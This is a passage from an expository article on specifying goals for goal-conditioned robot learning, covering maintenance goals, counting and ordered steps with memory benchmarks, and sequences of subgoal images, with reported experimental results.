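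Whether a robot trained to reach a goal also stays there depends on the physics of the task. The humanoid lunged at the target at full speed and fell over on arrival. The arm hit the cube so hard that the cube slid past the target. The four-legged robot also overshot, but it was stable enough to turn around and come back, so it spent most of the episode at the goal even though it got no reward for staying there.

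Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then changed the definition of arrival so that it counted only after the agent had remained in the goal region for k consecutive steps. The policy still received a single goal as input. With k = 20, the arm achieved near-maximal scores on both measures. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed as it approached the target and spent nearly 600 steps there.

They also measured an exit probability p, roughly the chance of finding the agent outside the region after it had completed its k steps inside. For k = 1, p was about 1 in both tasks. For the arm it fell to 0.30 at k = 4 and to about 0 at k = 32. The humanoid needed longer stays: p was still near 1 at k = 8 and fell to 0.43 at k = 32. In an episode of H steps, they prove that

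expected steps at the goal ≥ (1 − p)·(H − expected arrival time),

where arrival means completing the required stay and an agent that never arrives counts as arriving at H. With H = 1,000, p = 0.43 and an average arrival at step 200, the agent spends at least 456 steps at the goal. Raising k lowers p, though a longer required stay is also harder to achieve in the first place.

An objective that rewards staying at a goal doesn't guarantee the longest stay. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) greatly improved the contrastive method by using much deeper networks. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared their method, with up to 32 layers, against this deeper contrastive method, with up to 64. Agents trained with their method spent substantially more time at the goal in seven of twelve environments.

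Swaminathan and colleagues' results suggest that practice is another factor. Their waypoints are places the agent has visited before, and each remains the target for 25 steps, so the agent often arrives early and has to wait there. On the cylinder task, once the agent with waypoints had reached the goal region, it spent 66 per cent of the remaining steps there, compared with 39 per cent for the agent without them. In a version of the task with more distant targets, the figures were 61 and 36 per cent. The lower success rate with waypoints is clear across the five training runs on the first task, but the confidence intervals for total time at the goal overlap.

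### One property or the whole scene

In these simulations, Swaminathan and colleagues define the goal as a set of coordinates, which a fixed rule extracts from the full state, such as the robot's position in navigation or the object's position in pushing. A humanoid standing on its target can therefore shift its feet to keep its balance without losing any time at the goal. If the goal were a photograph scored by strict pixel distance, each of those movements would lower the score.

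The rule for extracting coordinates specifies which property matters, and a photograph doesn't. Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a set of constraints on one or more consecutive states. An image goal is among the strictest because it specifies a single point in the state space, whereas a target position specifies a whole region. A maintenance goal usually specifies a region too. For example, "Keep the cup within ten degrees of vertical" constrains only the cup's tilt.

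The difference matters most when the scene has to change while the condition holds. Suppose a robot must keep a cup level while crossing a room. If the designer photographs the level cup at the start and rewards every matching frame, the robot gets the most reward by not moving. If the photograph shows the level cup at the far side, the reward starts only on arrival, and the cup may tilt on the way. A distance measure that ignored everything except tilt would solve the problem, but the designer would have to choose it. The same photograph could also be used for "keep the cup in the left gripper" or "keep the light on", and each would need a different measure.

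Even after choosing the right property, a designer must decide how many lapses are acceptable. Time at the goal is a sum over steps, so time at the goal in other steps can make up for a lapse. If policy B lets the door close for one step at step 20, it loses only 0.12 of its 4.30, less than 3 per cent. That may not matter for a door, but a full cup spills if it tips even once.

Bloor and colleagues make a related distinction for industrial plants. Standard constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected total of violations, so individual violations can still occur. Plants typically need the constraints to hold at every time step, during training as well as afterwards. Even a high probability of compliance at each step may not be enough. If the condition holds with probability 0.99 at each step and lapses are independent, the probability of a hundred steps without a lapse is 0.99¹⁰⁰,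 or about 37 per cent.

### Maintenance goals in planning

Researchers in AI planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions in advance, distinguished achievement goals from maintenance goals long before the current work on goal images. An achievement goal, also called a reachability goal, is a condition on only the final state of a plan. In the 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed planning methods for "temporally extended goals", a broader class of conditions on the whole sequence of states. In temporal logic, a maintenance goal uses the operator "always", and the stay reading of a photograph, which means reaching the pictured state and remaining there, is "eventually always".

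A goal such as opening a door is met the first time the door is open, and a plan that hasn't opened it yet may still do so. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a cup level, fails as soon as the condition is broken, and success is certain only when the whole period is over. A robot can satisfy many maintenance goals by doing nothing, since a cup that nobody touches stays level. Maintenance goals are therefore usually paired with something to achieve, such as delivering the cup.

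Goal-conditioned learning was slower to include such combinations. Colas and colleagues' survey lists them as an open challenge, giving the example of walking as fast as possible while keeping power consumption below a threshold. Every reinforcement learning method they reviewed used goals whose completion could be judged from a single state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also describe the difficulty of reducing some goals to a single state as a limitation of the approach.

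### Restoring a condition and meeting it again

A robot with a maintenance goal may also have to restore the condition after a disturbance. If a draught pulls the door from the gripper and shuts it, a reward for every step with the door open encourages the robot to reopen it quickly. But the robot can learn how to do this only if its training includes such disturbances, and episodes that end when the door first opens leave them out.

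A photograph adds another difficulty, because any departure from the pictured scene lowers the robot's score. Suppose the photograph also shows a cup on the counter, and a person picks the cup up to drink from it. The score falls, and the robot could raise it again by taking the cup from the person and putting it back. If the goal mentioned only the door, moving the cup would not affect the score.

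In planning research, k-maintainability sets a deadline for restoring a condition after a disturbance. From any state that a disturbance can produce, the agent must be able to restore the condition within k steps, provided that no further disturbance occurs in that time. This requirement is weaker than keeping the condition true at every step, which no agent could guarantee if outside events can break it. Neither a target image nor a reward at each step sets such a deadline.

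Other conditions have to lapse and be met again. A robot on patrol must keep returning to the kitchen and the hall, so it can't stay in either. Suppose the two rooms are four steps apart, the robot starts in the kitchen, and every step in either room earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the kitchen earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Walking back and forth earns a reward only every fourth step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91. So adding a second picture that shows the hall doesn't make the robot patrol.

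Recharging has a similar structure, but a low battery triggers it. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* treats keeping the battery at 10 per cent or more as a maintenance goal. The robot has to return to the charger repeatedly and leave each time to do its other work. If its goal were a photograph of itself on the charger, with a reward for staying, it would remain there permanently. The right time to recharge also depends on the charge level, which a camera view of the room may not show.

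*Search control in planning for temporally extended goals* (Kabanza and Thiébaux, 2005) discusses goals of this type, including the goal of achieving a condition whenever some fact becomes true. Such a goal contains several intermediate goals for different points in the execution, sometimes in a cycle, so the agent's target state changes as it acts. A patrolling robot should go to the hall after visiting the kitchen, then back to the kitchen. The designer can express this by adding one bit to the state that records which room the robot visited last, and rewarding the robot only when it arrives in the other room. If the starting position counts as the first arrival, patrolling still earns 2.91, while staying in the kitchen now earns 1.

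## Doing steps in order and a set number of times

The patrolling robot's extra bit records which room it visited last. The designer needs this bit to compute the reward, and the robot needs it to choose a direction when it is halfway between the kitchen and the hall. Similarly, when a task requires doing steps in order or a set number of times, the objective has to specify what the robot must do, and the policy needs a record of how much of it the robot has done.

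### Frames that look alike

Suppose a robot has to press a blue button three times and then a yellow button once. Both buttons spring back, and the arm lifts clear after each press. A counter c starts at 0 and goes up by one with every press:

| Moment | Camera frame | c | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Arm above blue, both buttons up | 0 | Press blue |
| After the first press | Arm above blue, both buttons up | 1 | Press blue |
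| After the second press | Arm above blue, both buttons up | 2 | Press blue |
| After the third press | Arm above blue, both buttons up | 3 | Move to yellow |
| On reaching yellow | Arm above yellow, both buttons up | 3 | Press yellow |
| After the yellow press | Arm above yellow, both buttons up | 4 | Stop |

The four frames above the blue button are identical, but the correct action is different for one of them. The frames above the yellow button are also identical, but the correct action is to press the first time and stop the second.

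A policy that receives only the current frame and the instruction has the same action probabilities in identical frames, so it can get the count right only by luck. Suppose the starting frame does look different, so that the first press is certain, and that the policy presses again with probability q each time the arm lifts. It then makes exactly N presses with probability

q^(N−1)·(1 − q),

which is highest at q = (N − 1)/N. The best possible success rate is 25 per cent for two presses and about 15 per cent for three.

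The counter removes the ambiguity. Its five values fit in three bits, and it amounts to a small finite-state machine that advances with each press. Recent frames are a poor substitute unless they reach back to the first press, because a window that covers only the latest press looks the same after the second press as after the third.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as dependent on a hidden state if two histories can end on nearly identical observations o and o′ (d(o, o′) ≤ ε) but the best policy acts differently after each. By this definition, a long task, or one in which something blocks the camera, requires memory only if the right action depends on the past.

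### Missing counts and lost counts

A robot that presses the blue button four times instead of three may never have been given the number, which a photograph of the finished scene can't supply. In that case it needs a clearer instruction, and better memory won't help. Or it may have been told to "press blue three times" and lost count, in which case it needs better memory rather than a clearer instruction.

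Tests of robot memory usually give the required number or order in words or show it in the scene. Their scores therefore measure how well a policy keeps track of its progress, and a high score doesn't show that a goal image can convey the number or order. If the scene shows this information only in the first frame, the robot has to remember it as well as its progress.

### How much of the past a task requires

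Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, classify tasks by the smallest number of past observations that a policy must retain to act optimally, in addition to the current observation and the instruction:

- M(0): the current observation is enough. Most existing benchmarks for robot arms contain tasks of this kind.
- M(1): the policy needs one past observation. In Put Back Block, the robot moves a block to the centre, presses a button and returns the block to the pad it came from.
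- M(n): the policy needs two or more past observations or recorded events. In Press Button, the robot presses two buttons according to displayed digits and then presses a confirmation button. In Cover Blocks, it covers coloured blocks from left to right and then uncovers them in the order red, green, blue.

The policy receives only the overall instruction. If an operator announced each step in turn, any of these tasks would become M(0), because the operator would do the remembering.

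Taken literally, the formal definition is too loose, because the rule that selects the retained frame may use the entire history. It could return the opening frame until all the presses are done, and then a frame with the finger on the button. That single frame would be enough to determine when to stop, so Press Button would count as M(1). In practice, Chen and colleagues find the points at which the current view allows more than one action and count the separate past events needed to choose the right one. Ten people given only these written instructions agreed with the designers' labels 96 per cent of the time on average.

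RMBench contains five M(1) tasks and four M(n) tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. Chen and colleagues trained eight policies on 50 demonstrations per task and tested each in 100 trials per task. The table gives success rates for three of these policies: π0.5, a general-purpose VLA without long-term memory; MemoryVLA, which retrieves stored features of earlier frames; and Mem-0, their own system.

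| Task | Class | π0.5 | MemoryVLA | Mem-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and Pick Up | M(1) | 9% | 0% | 4% |
| Rearrange Blocks | M(1) | 13% | 22% | 89% |
| Put Back Block | M(1) | 11% | 50% | 90% |
| Swap Blocks | M(1) | 24% | 17% | 67% |
| Swap T | M(1) | 15% | 9% | 14% |
| Battery Try | M(n) | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Blocks Ranking Try | M(n) | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Cover Blocks | M(n) | 0% | 40% | 68% |
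| Press Button | M(n) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the M(n) tasks, Mem-0 combines a VLM planner with a policy that moves the arms. The planner uses a list of completed subtasks, each stored with its last frame, to choose the next one. The arm policy keeps features of the first frame of the current subtask and of the 30 most recent frames, and a small classifier detects when the subtask is over. Without the list of completed subtasks, average success on the M(n) tasks fell from 28.5 to 4.8 per cent. But in Cover Blocks, success rose from 68 to 92 per cent when Chen and colleagues removed the stored first frame. Mem-0 was also trained with labels that mark the end of each subtask, which π0.5 and MemoryVLA did not use, so memory may not explain its whole lead.

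None of the eight policies completed Press Button in any trial. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how little the picture changes when a button goes down. Mem-0's classifier sometimes accepted a failed press, so the robot made too few successful presses, and sometimes missed a successful one, so the robot pressed again. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the classifier with exact signals from the simulator, success rose only to 14 per cent, so poor detection of finished subtasks can't account for most of the failures.

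### Counts that stay visible

Some tasks mention a number but don't require the robot to keep count. A robot stacking three blocks, for example, can check its progress by looking at the stack. HIDE, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, has five simulated repetition tasks, and the count is hidden in only two of them. The table compares SAM2Act, a policy without memory, with SAM2Act+, which adds a bank of past visual features, and with SEEK, Shi and colleagues' own system. Each figure comes from 25 trials.

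| Task | Does the scene show the count? | SAM2Act | SAM2Act+ | SEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button one to five times | No | 16% | 32% | 92% |
| Press a button on a television remote one to three times | No | 12% | 32% | 52% |
| Stack two to four blocks | Yes | 56% | 52% | 48% |
| Stack one or two cups on another cup | Yes | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| Put one to three blocks into an open container | Yes | 76% | 68% | 80% |

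Memory made a large difference only in the tasks that hide the count. In the others, SEEK and SAM2Act differed by at most three trials, and a photograph of the finished stack could serve as the goal because the number is visible in the final scene.

SEEK stores its six most recent interactions, retrieves one older view that resembles the present one, and keeps an explicit stage counter, which advances when the network predicts that a stage has ended. Adding the counter raised average success on the repetition tasks by 14 percentage points. Storing only two recent interactions did not help. The average was 44 per cent with two, compared with 46 per cent with none and 62 per cent with six. On a real arm, SEEK pressed a button the requested number of times in 76 per cent of 25 trials, compared with 32 per cent for SAM2Act+ and 0 per cent for π0.5.

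RVT, another policy without a memory component, scored 68 per cent on the simulated button task. If the five counts were equally common and the frames identical, the best memoryless policy would average about 32 per cent. Something in RVT's input probably revealed how far the attempt had progressed, so a good score on a counting task does not prove that a policy counts.

### Compressing the whole history

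If a policy receives every past frame, its input grows with each step. *Mem4Act* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a history of any length into 512 vectors. It first reduces each past frame to 16 vectors and adds the time and the robot's joint state. Each group of memory vectors then draws on a short stretch of the history, followed by progressively longer ones, which keeps the whole memory from concentrating on the same few striking moments.

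Such a memory is hard to train by imitation alone because, as Mem4Act notes, different histories can require the same immediate action. In a task that requires three presses, the demonstrator presses again after both the first and the second, so imitating the recorded actions does not directly train the network to store those two moments differently. The difference matters only after the next press, when the demonstrator either presses again or stops. Mem4Act therefore trains the memory before the policy, to answer questions about past events and reconstruct the visual features of key frames.

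A single Mem4Act policy, trained on all nine RMBench tasks together, averaged 61 per cent, compared with the 42 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for Mem-0. Mem4Act did less well on *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 one-arm tasks covering temporal, spatial, object and procedural memory. It succeeded in just under half of the trials, still more than the other systems in the comparison.

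### A written log of completed steps

The counter can also be a sentence. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) records progress as text, for example that the robot has pressed the blue button twice. At regular intervals, a VLM takes the current frame, the text and the current command, and outputs either an event from a fixed list, such as "pressed blue button", or no event. After an event, the same VLM, now without an image, updates the text and issues the next command. A separate VLA carries out the command.

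Only the detection step depends on what a press looks like. The counting happens in text, and the VLA has to learn only how to press once. This division allowed HeLM to count beyond the one to three presses in its training examples. On a real arm, it had 100 per cent success with up to seven presses. When the task was to press coloured buttons in a given order, HeLM trained on three-step sequences and succeeded at least 77 per cent of the time with up to seven steps.

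Kim and colleagues compared HeLM with three alternatives on their own tasks, running five trials of each task variant. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every press in the right order and then stopped.

| Form of memory | One to three presses, 15 trials | Three buttons in order, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Written log (HeLM) | 100% | 88% |
| Stored pictures of events | 0% | 87% |
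| Compressed visual features | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The version with stored pictures uses the same VLM and the same training labels for events as HeLM, so comparing the two is a fair test of text against images. The stored-picture version handled the order of three differently coloured buttons almost as well as HeLM. But in the counting task, its stored pictures all showed the same blue button, and it failed to stop after the last press. The zeros in the last two rows are harder to interpret because both policies lack an explicit stopping mechanism, so they might have failed even with a perfect count.

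Kim and colleagues also report a less strict score, the share of required subtasks that the robot completed. A robot that should press red, green and blue but presses red, red and blue gets two thirds. The policy without memory averaged 17 per cent on this score over five tasks, although it never completed a whole task correctly.

They also tested HeLM on LIBERO-Mem, another group's simulated benchmark, which Chung, Hanyu and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025). Two of its ten tasks require tracking over a short period, six require tracking counts, sequences or relations for longer, and two involve hidden objects. Over 20 trials per task, π0.5 alone succeeded in 10 per cent of trials on the six longer tracking tasks, and HeLM with π0.5 as its VLA succeeded in 46 per cent. With the planner but without the written log, the success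 rate was zero, so the planner alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the two tasks with hidden objects, HeLM and π0.5 both scored 87.5 per cent.

HeLM's main weakness is detection, which caused about 64 per cent of its failures on the real arm. If the VLM falsely detects a press, the system can't correct the log entry. The VLM can also miss an event that begins and ends between two checks. A person has to list the relevant events for each task in advance.

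### Pictures saved at the end of a step

*KeyMemVLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores camera images from selected moments. An annotator chooses the subtasks whose completion shows progress or provides evidence for a later decision, and a script labels their final frames in the demonstrations. The policy learns to predict these moments along with its next actions, and it saves the image when one arrives. To find the heaviest of four boxes, for example, it saves the frame in which the scale shows a box's weight, but not the one in which the box is back in its place. The policy also names the current subtask in words before choosing actions.

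KMBench, a set of eight simulated tasks by the same group, includes two that require counting. In Two-Bin Count, the robot drops a specified number of blocks into each of two bins. The blocks disappear after they land, and the target numbers appear only in the opening frame. KeyMemVLA succeeded in 97 per cent of 100 trials, compared with 35 per cent for EventVLA, an earlier system that also saves pictures, and 24 per cent for π0.5. In Conveyor Color Count, the robot moves every block to a conveyor but counts only those of one colour. KeyMemVLA succeeded in 57 per cent of trials, EventVLA in 10 per cent and π0.5 in 1 per cent. Over all eight tasks, KeyMemVLA averaged 69 per cent with saved pictures and 22 per cent without them. In one task from a small test on a real arm, with ten trials per system, the robot had to press a button a given number of times. KeyMemVLA completed six trials and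 π0.5 one.

Saved pictures have a capacity limit that a written number doesn't. KeyMemVLA stores at most five or six pictures, depending on the benchmark, and deletes the oldest when it needs room. If the pictures of each finished press look identical, a full memory looks the same after the seventh press as after the eighth. Two-Bin Count stays within the limit because it requires at most three blocks in each of its two bins, and the memory holds six pictures.

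HeLM did better with text than with pictures, but KeyMemVLA, the policy from Zhang and colleagues, did better with pictures. On RoboTwin-MeM, a benchmark from the developers of EventVLA, it averaged 93 per cent with saved pictures, 54 per cent with text and 72 per cent with both. The difference probably has two causes. Some of these tasks depend on details that a short description may omit, such as a briefly visible colour. KeyMemVLA also writes its text when it predicts that a subtask will end, without ever checking that the subtask has ended, whereas HeLM waits until the VLM detects the event. A number is easy to put into words, so text seems the better choice for counting as long as something confirms each event.

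Results from one benchmark don't carry over reliably to another. On RMBench, saving pictures lowered KeyMemVLA's average from 68 to 65 per cent overall and from 62.5 to 49.5 per cent on the M(n) tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the opening frame and a few recent ones, which the policy receives anyway, contain enough information for many of these tasks. Mem-0, which had the highest average in the RMBench paper, scored zero on all eight tasks of RoboTwin-MeM.

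### Counting presses by force

All these systems rely on a camera to detect that something has happened. If a button moves by only a millimetre or two and the arm hides it, even a complete video may not show whether a press succeeded. A wrist sensor still registers a sharp rise in force. *FM-VLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of such forces as the robot's memory.

Sensors on both wrists of Li and colleagues' robot measure force and torque along three axes, 100 times a second. An autoencoder compresses the record of these measurements since the start of the attempt into a fixed number of vectors. The policy receives these vectors along with the current images and about a second of recent joint positions. Li and colleagues noticed that the network could use the length of the record to tell how much time had passed and ignore the forces in it. To prevent this, they added faint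 noise of random length, up to ten seconds, to the start of each record during training.

They tested the system on three tasks of their own, with 18 trials per task. The robot had to press a button one to three times, wipe a bowl one to three times, or find a block under one of two identical cups.

| Memory | Button | Bowl | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0.5) | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
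| Past images | 6 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Force record only | 0 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Recent joint positions only | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Force record and joint positions | 13 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The force record alone was useless for the button task. Li and colleagues observed that a policy with only this record tended to repeat movements before making contact, because it had no information about its recent motion. A policy that also had joint positions pressed the button the right number of times in 13 trials, compared with six for the policy that stored past images. The trials are few, but the bowl task shows a similar pattern.

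The cup task was also meant to require memory, since the robot has to know which cup it has already lifted. One second of past joint positions was enough to solve it every time, so it needed much less history than counting presses did.

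## Sequences of subgoal images

A list of pictures gives a robot the order of the steps and lets it track its progress, because the current picture's position in the list works as a counter. Each picture is a subgoal image, which shows an intermediate scene the robot should reach on the way. For a robot fetching water, the list might show the cup under the tap, then above the mat, then standing on it.

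Most systems follow the same cycle. A goal-conditioned policy receives the current camera frame and the first picture, and acts to make the two match. Once a switching rule determines that the robot has reached the picture or spent too long on it, the next picture becomes the goal, and the robot continues from wherever it ended up. The pictures can come from a demonstration, a search or an image generator.

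### Frames from a demonstration

In *Zero-Shot Visual Imitation*, Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2018) gave robots camera frames from a demonstration without the actions that produced them. The robots had to find the actions using a policy trained on earlier random practice. In about 60,000 practice moves for the rope tasks, a robot picked up the rope at a random point and put it down somewhere else, but never produced a knot.

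Several different actions can lead from one frame to the next, so training a policy only to copy the recorded action penalises equally good alternatives. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the frame that an action would produce. They added a term to the policy's training objective that compares the predicted frame with the recorded one and is small whenever the two match. They reasoned that, for most tasks, reaching the goal matters more than how the agent reaches it, so the method deliberately gives less weight to how the agent gets from one image to the next.

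The switching rule uses another network, the goal recogniser, which is trained on pairs of frames from the robot's own practice. Frames a few actions apart count as a match, and frames more than a fixed margin apart count as a mismatch. The robot moves to the next subgoal when the recogniser detects a match or when it reaches a step limit.

When shown pictures of a person tying a knot, a robot tied the knot in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier method that only copied actions. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. In an unfamiliar office, a wheeled robot given a single goal image reached places in the same room in six of eight runs, but could not reach other rooms this way. When given a series of landmark pictures instead, it reached every landmark in two of three runs on each of two longer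 routes. Three further runs in different lighting all failed.

A switching rule can also be much simpler. *Learning Rope Manipulation Policies Using Dense Object Descriptors* (2020) combines a fixed number of attempts at each picture with a hand-tuned threshold for how much the rope in the camera image overlaps the rope in the picture. The robot gets three attempts when the rope lies flat but only one when the rope has to cross itself, because a bad move there tends to leave a tangle that is hard to undo.

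### Pictures found by search

A robot given only the final picture can also search for useful subgoals itself. In *Hierarchical Foresight*, Nair and Finn (2019) give the example of a photograph of an open drawer with a book in it. The photograph barely guides the robot until the last stage of the task, whereas a picture of the gripper on the drawer handle is useful from the start.

Their system has one model that generates plausible pictures of the scene and another that predicts the video a series of actions would produce. For any two pictures, a planner can use the second model to estimate the cost C of getting from one to the other. With a current scene s₀, a goal g and K subgoals, the search looks for

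min over s₁, …, s_K of max{C(s₀, s₁), C(s₁, s₂), …, C(s_K, g)},

the list whose hardest segment is as easy as possible. Minimising the total cost wouldn't necessarily break up the task. If the start and the goal lie ten units apart on a straight line, a subgoal one unit from the start gives segments of 1 and 9, and a subgoal in the middle gives 5 and 5. The totals are equal, but the hardest segment falls from 9 to 5. In practice the choice made little difference: with two subgoals in a simulated maze, success was 54 per cent with the maximum and 53 per cent with the average.

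The subgoals themselves helped more. In the same maze, success rose from 33 per cent with no subgoals to 47 per cent with one. On a simulated desk, where the arm had to close a door and push two blocks off the table, success was about 15 per cent with either no subgoals or one, and over 42 per cent with two. Both experiments used 100 trials. Nair and Finn also applied the search to camera images from a real robot, but they only inspected the resulting subgoal images and didn't have a robot try to reach them.

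LEAP, the system in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), searches for subgoals among compressed representations of images. It uses the goal-conditioned policy to estimate whether the robot can get from one subgoal to the next, so its plans depend on what that policy has learned to do.

Subgoals found in this way make a scene easier to reach, but they add nothing to the person's instruction. For one task on the simulated desk, Nair and Finn's search selected subgoals for pushing a block first and then sliding the door. A person who wanted the door closed first could not have specified that with a goal image, since the final picture is the same either way. A demonstration does convey the order, because the person chose it.

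### Pictures generated from an instruction

A written instruction can supply the order too. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues, 2020) introduced IFIG, a system in which one policy receives an instruction and the compressed current image and outputs the next goal in the same compressed form. A second policy, trained by the RIG method, moves the arm towards that goal, and the cycle repeats. In simulation, a robot arm had to push one or two pucks to places named in short instructions. IFIG brought the pucks closer to their targets than a policy that acted directly on the pixels. It also outperformed two systems that had the objects' exact positions. The training reward depended only on the distance between the objects and their targets, so the intermediate goals just had to lead to the right arrangement.

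SuSIE, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), uses a model trained to edit photographs according to written instructions. After further training on robot video, the model edits the current camera frame to show the scene a short time later. A low-level policy moves the robot towards the state shown in that image, and the model then edits the new camera frame. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row, SuSIE completed the first instruction in 87 per cent of trials and all five in 26 per cent, in an environment not used in training.

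On a real arm, SuSIE also succeeded at difficult grasps where a goal-conditioned policy failed even with the true final image. The paper attributes this to the subgoals' precise guidance. A picture of the next moment can show where the gripper should be, while the final picture shows where the object should end up.

GHIL-Glue builds on SuSIE by filtering the generated subgoals, aiming to remove those that drift from the task. Chatterjee and colleagues used its low-level policy as one of the policies for testing their own generator, SGE-Goal.

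SGE-Goal makes one picture for each simple task, showing the scene after the task is finished. An instruction such as "open the drawer and put the apple in it" becomes two tasks, each with its own picture. The program first marks the region of the image that contains the object to be moved. A fine-tuned image model then predicts the region where the object will end up. Finally, a second fine-tuned model uses both regions to paint the goal image. During training, this model was penalised for changing anything outside those regions.

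Chatterjee and colleagues varied only the source of the pictures given to the robot's policy, GR-MG, which also receives the written instruction. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in CALVIN for chains of one, three and five tasks.

| Source of the goal images | One task | Three tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal images | 73.6 | not tested | not tested |
| SGE-Goal | 73.1 | 47.3 | 30.9 |
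| SGE-Goal's editor without its training | 50.3 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| Same editor, trained without marked regions | 50.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, a commercial editor | 63.3 | 18.1 | 4.4 |
| SuSIE | 55.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| No image, instruction only | 59.0 | 13.1 | 0.2 |

For a single task, using pictures from the untrained editor or SuSIE gave worse results than using no picture, so a misleading picture can do more harm than having none. Nearly all of SGE-Goal's advantage over the untrained editor came from the marked regions, since training without them barely changed the result.

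In longer chains, each generator worked from its own previous picture instead of a new camera frame, so errors in one picture carried over to the next. If every task succeeded independently at the single-task rate, five in a row would succeed 21 per cent of the time with SGE-Goal and 10 per cent with Gemini. SGE-Goal did better than that and Gemini did worse, which is consistent with Gemini's pictures accumulating unwanted changes. This setup also disadvantages SuSIE, which normally predicts only a short way ahead and starts from a new camera frame each time.

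How closely SGE-Goal matches true goal images depends on the policy. With GHIL-Glue's policy, success on single tasks was 29.2 per cent for SGE-Goal and 39.0 per cent for the true images, and no generator completed a chain of five. With a third policy, trained by Chatterjee and colleagues, success was 34.7 per cent for SGE-Goal and 36.2 per cent for the true images when the policy received only the image. When it also received the instruction, success varied by only four points across all nine generators, because the policy could largely ignore the image.

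On a second simulated benchmark, designed to predict results on a real arm, SGE-Goal succeeded in 8 or 10 of 96 trials, depending on the editor, compared with 7 for SuSIE and 12 for Gemini. These differences are too small to rank the systems, and Chatterjee and colleagues ran no trials on a physical robot.

### What the list specifies

Suppose the switching rule accepts the K pictures at steps t₁ < t₂ < … < t_K. Whether an attempt succeeds then depends only on the frames at those steps, so the same-last-frame argument applies to each segment of the attempt.

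A sequence of subgoal images specifies order well as long as the steps look different. If the first image shows the cup on its side under the tap and the second shows it upright, a robot that fills the cup before rinsing the outside doesn't match the sequence. But a sequence permits only one order, so a person who wants the cup rinsed and the drawer closed, in either order, has to pick one or supply two sequences.

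Repetition is harder because the pictures can be identical. A list for pressing a blue button three times might contain one picture for each finished press, all showing the arm above the button and the button up. After one press, the camera frame matches all three, so the switching rule takes the robot through the rest of the list without another press. The list has to alternate between pictures of the button down and the button up, so that the robot must press again to match the next "down" picture. The program also has to remember its place in the list, since the frames look the same for every press. Finally, the robot has to distinguish up from down in the camera frames, which the robots in RMBench often failed to do.

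A list of fixed length also can't express "wipe the bowl until it is clean", where the number of repetitions depends on what happens.

A sequence of subgoal images cannot fully specify a maintenance goal, such as keeping a cup level, because the goal also applies between the images. The cup may be level at the tap, halfway across and above the mat, yet tip twice on the way. The sequence also cannot specify the manner of movement, because it contains no times. A robot that swings the cup across passes through the same images as one that carries it slowly.

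Like any goal image, each picture also fixes details that the person may not care about, such as the exact point the cup passes halfway to the mat. In a sequence of ten pictures, such details can interfere with the task at every picture, rather than only at the end as with a single goal image.

Policies don't respond to every detail of a subgoal image equally. Across the nine generators that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, the ones that changed the right object in the right way led to more successes, with rank correlations of about 0.9. How realistic the image looked had almost no relation to success. A policy can therefore work from a crude image, but its training determines which details it ignores, and the person who supplies the image can't choose them.

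### How many pictures to use

The obvious way to control what happens between two pictures is to add more pictures between them. Suppose a person films a robot carrying the cup for 60 seconds at ten frames a second. A list with only the last frame doesn't specify how the robot should carry the cup. A list with every fifth frame has 120 pictures, half a second apart, which leaves little time for the cup to tip between one picture and the next. A list with all 600 frames is the whole video.

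Even the full list doesn't forbid tipping. The pictures have no times attached, so a robot could match one, tip the cup, straighten it and then match the next. It usually won't, because a policy trained to reach a nearby scene tends to go there directly. The dense list therefore relies on the policy's training, rather than the objective, to keep the cup upright. A step limit for each picture would at least cap the length of any detour.

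A dense list also makes the robot copy accidents of the demonstration, such as a pause to adjust the grip or a detour around a chair that is no longer there. Pathak and colleagues kept only every fifth frame in their navigation tests so that the robot would rely less on the expert. They argue that a robot with fewer images to match is less sensitive to changes in the environment since the recording. However, the policy then has to do more on its own between images. Classical methods that match visual features between images could follow the route when given every frame but failed when given every fifth.

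Methods that search for subgoals keep lists short for a different reason. In Nair and Finn's system, eight numbers describe each picture, so the search has to choose 16 numbers for two subgoals and 40 for five, but it tests 200 candidate lists per round regardless of their length. Success in the maze dropped beyond two subgoals, and the method failed with five or more. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later reimplemented LEAP with at most three subgoals because longer lists made the search worse.

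The best spacing also depends on how far ahead the low-level planner plans. When Nair and Finn had theirs plan 10 or 15 steps ahead instead of 5, one subgoal worked better than two. The position of the subgoals matters too. They compared their search with an earlier method that predicts a likely frame between the start and the goal. On the desk tasks, its frames were plausible but too close to the start or the goal to help.

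### Switching errors and impossible scenes

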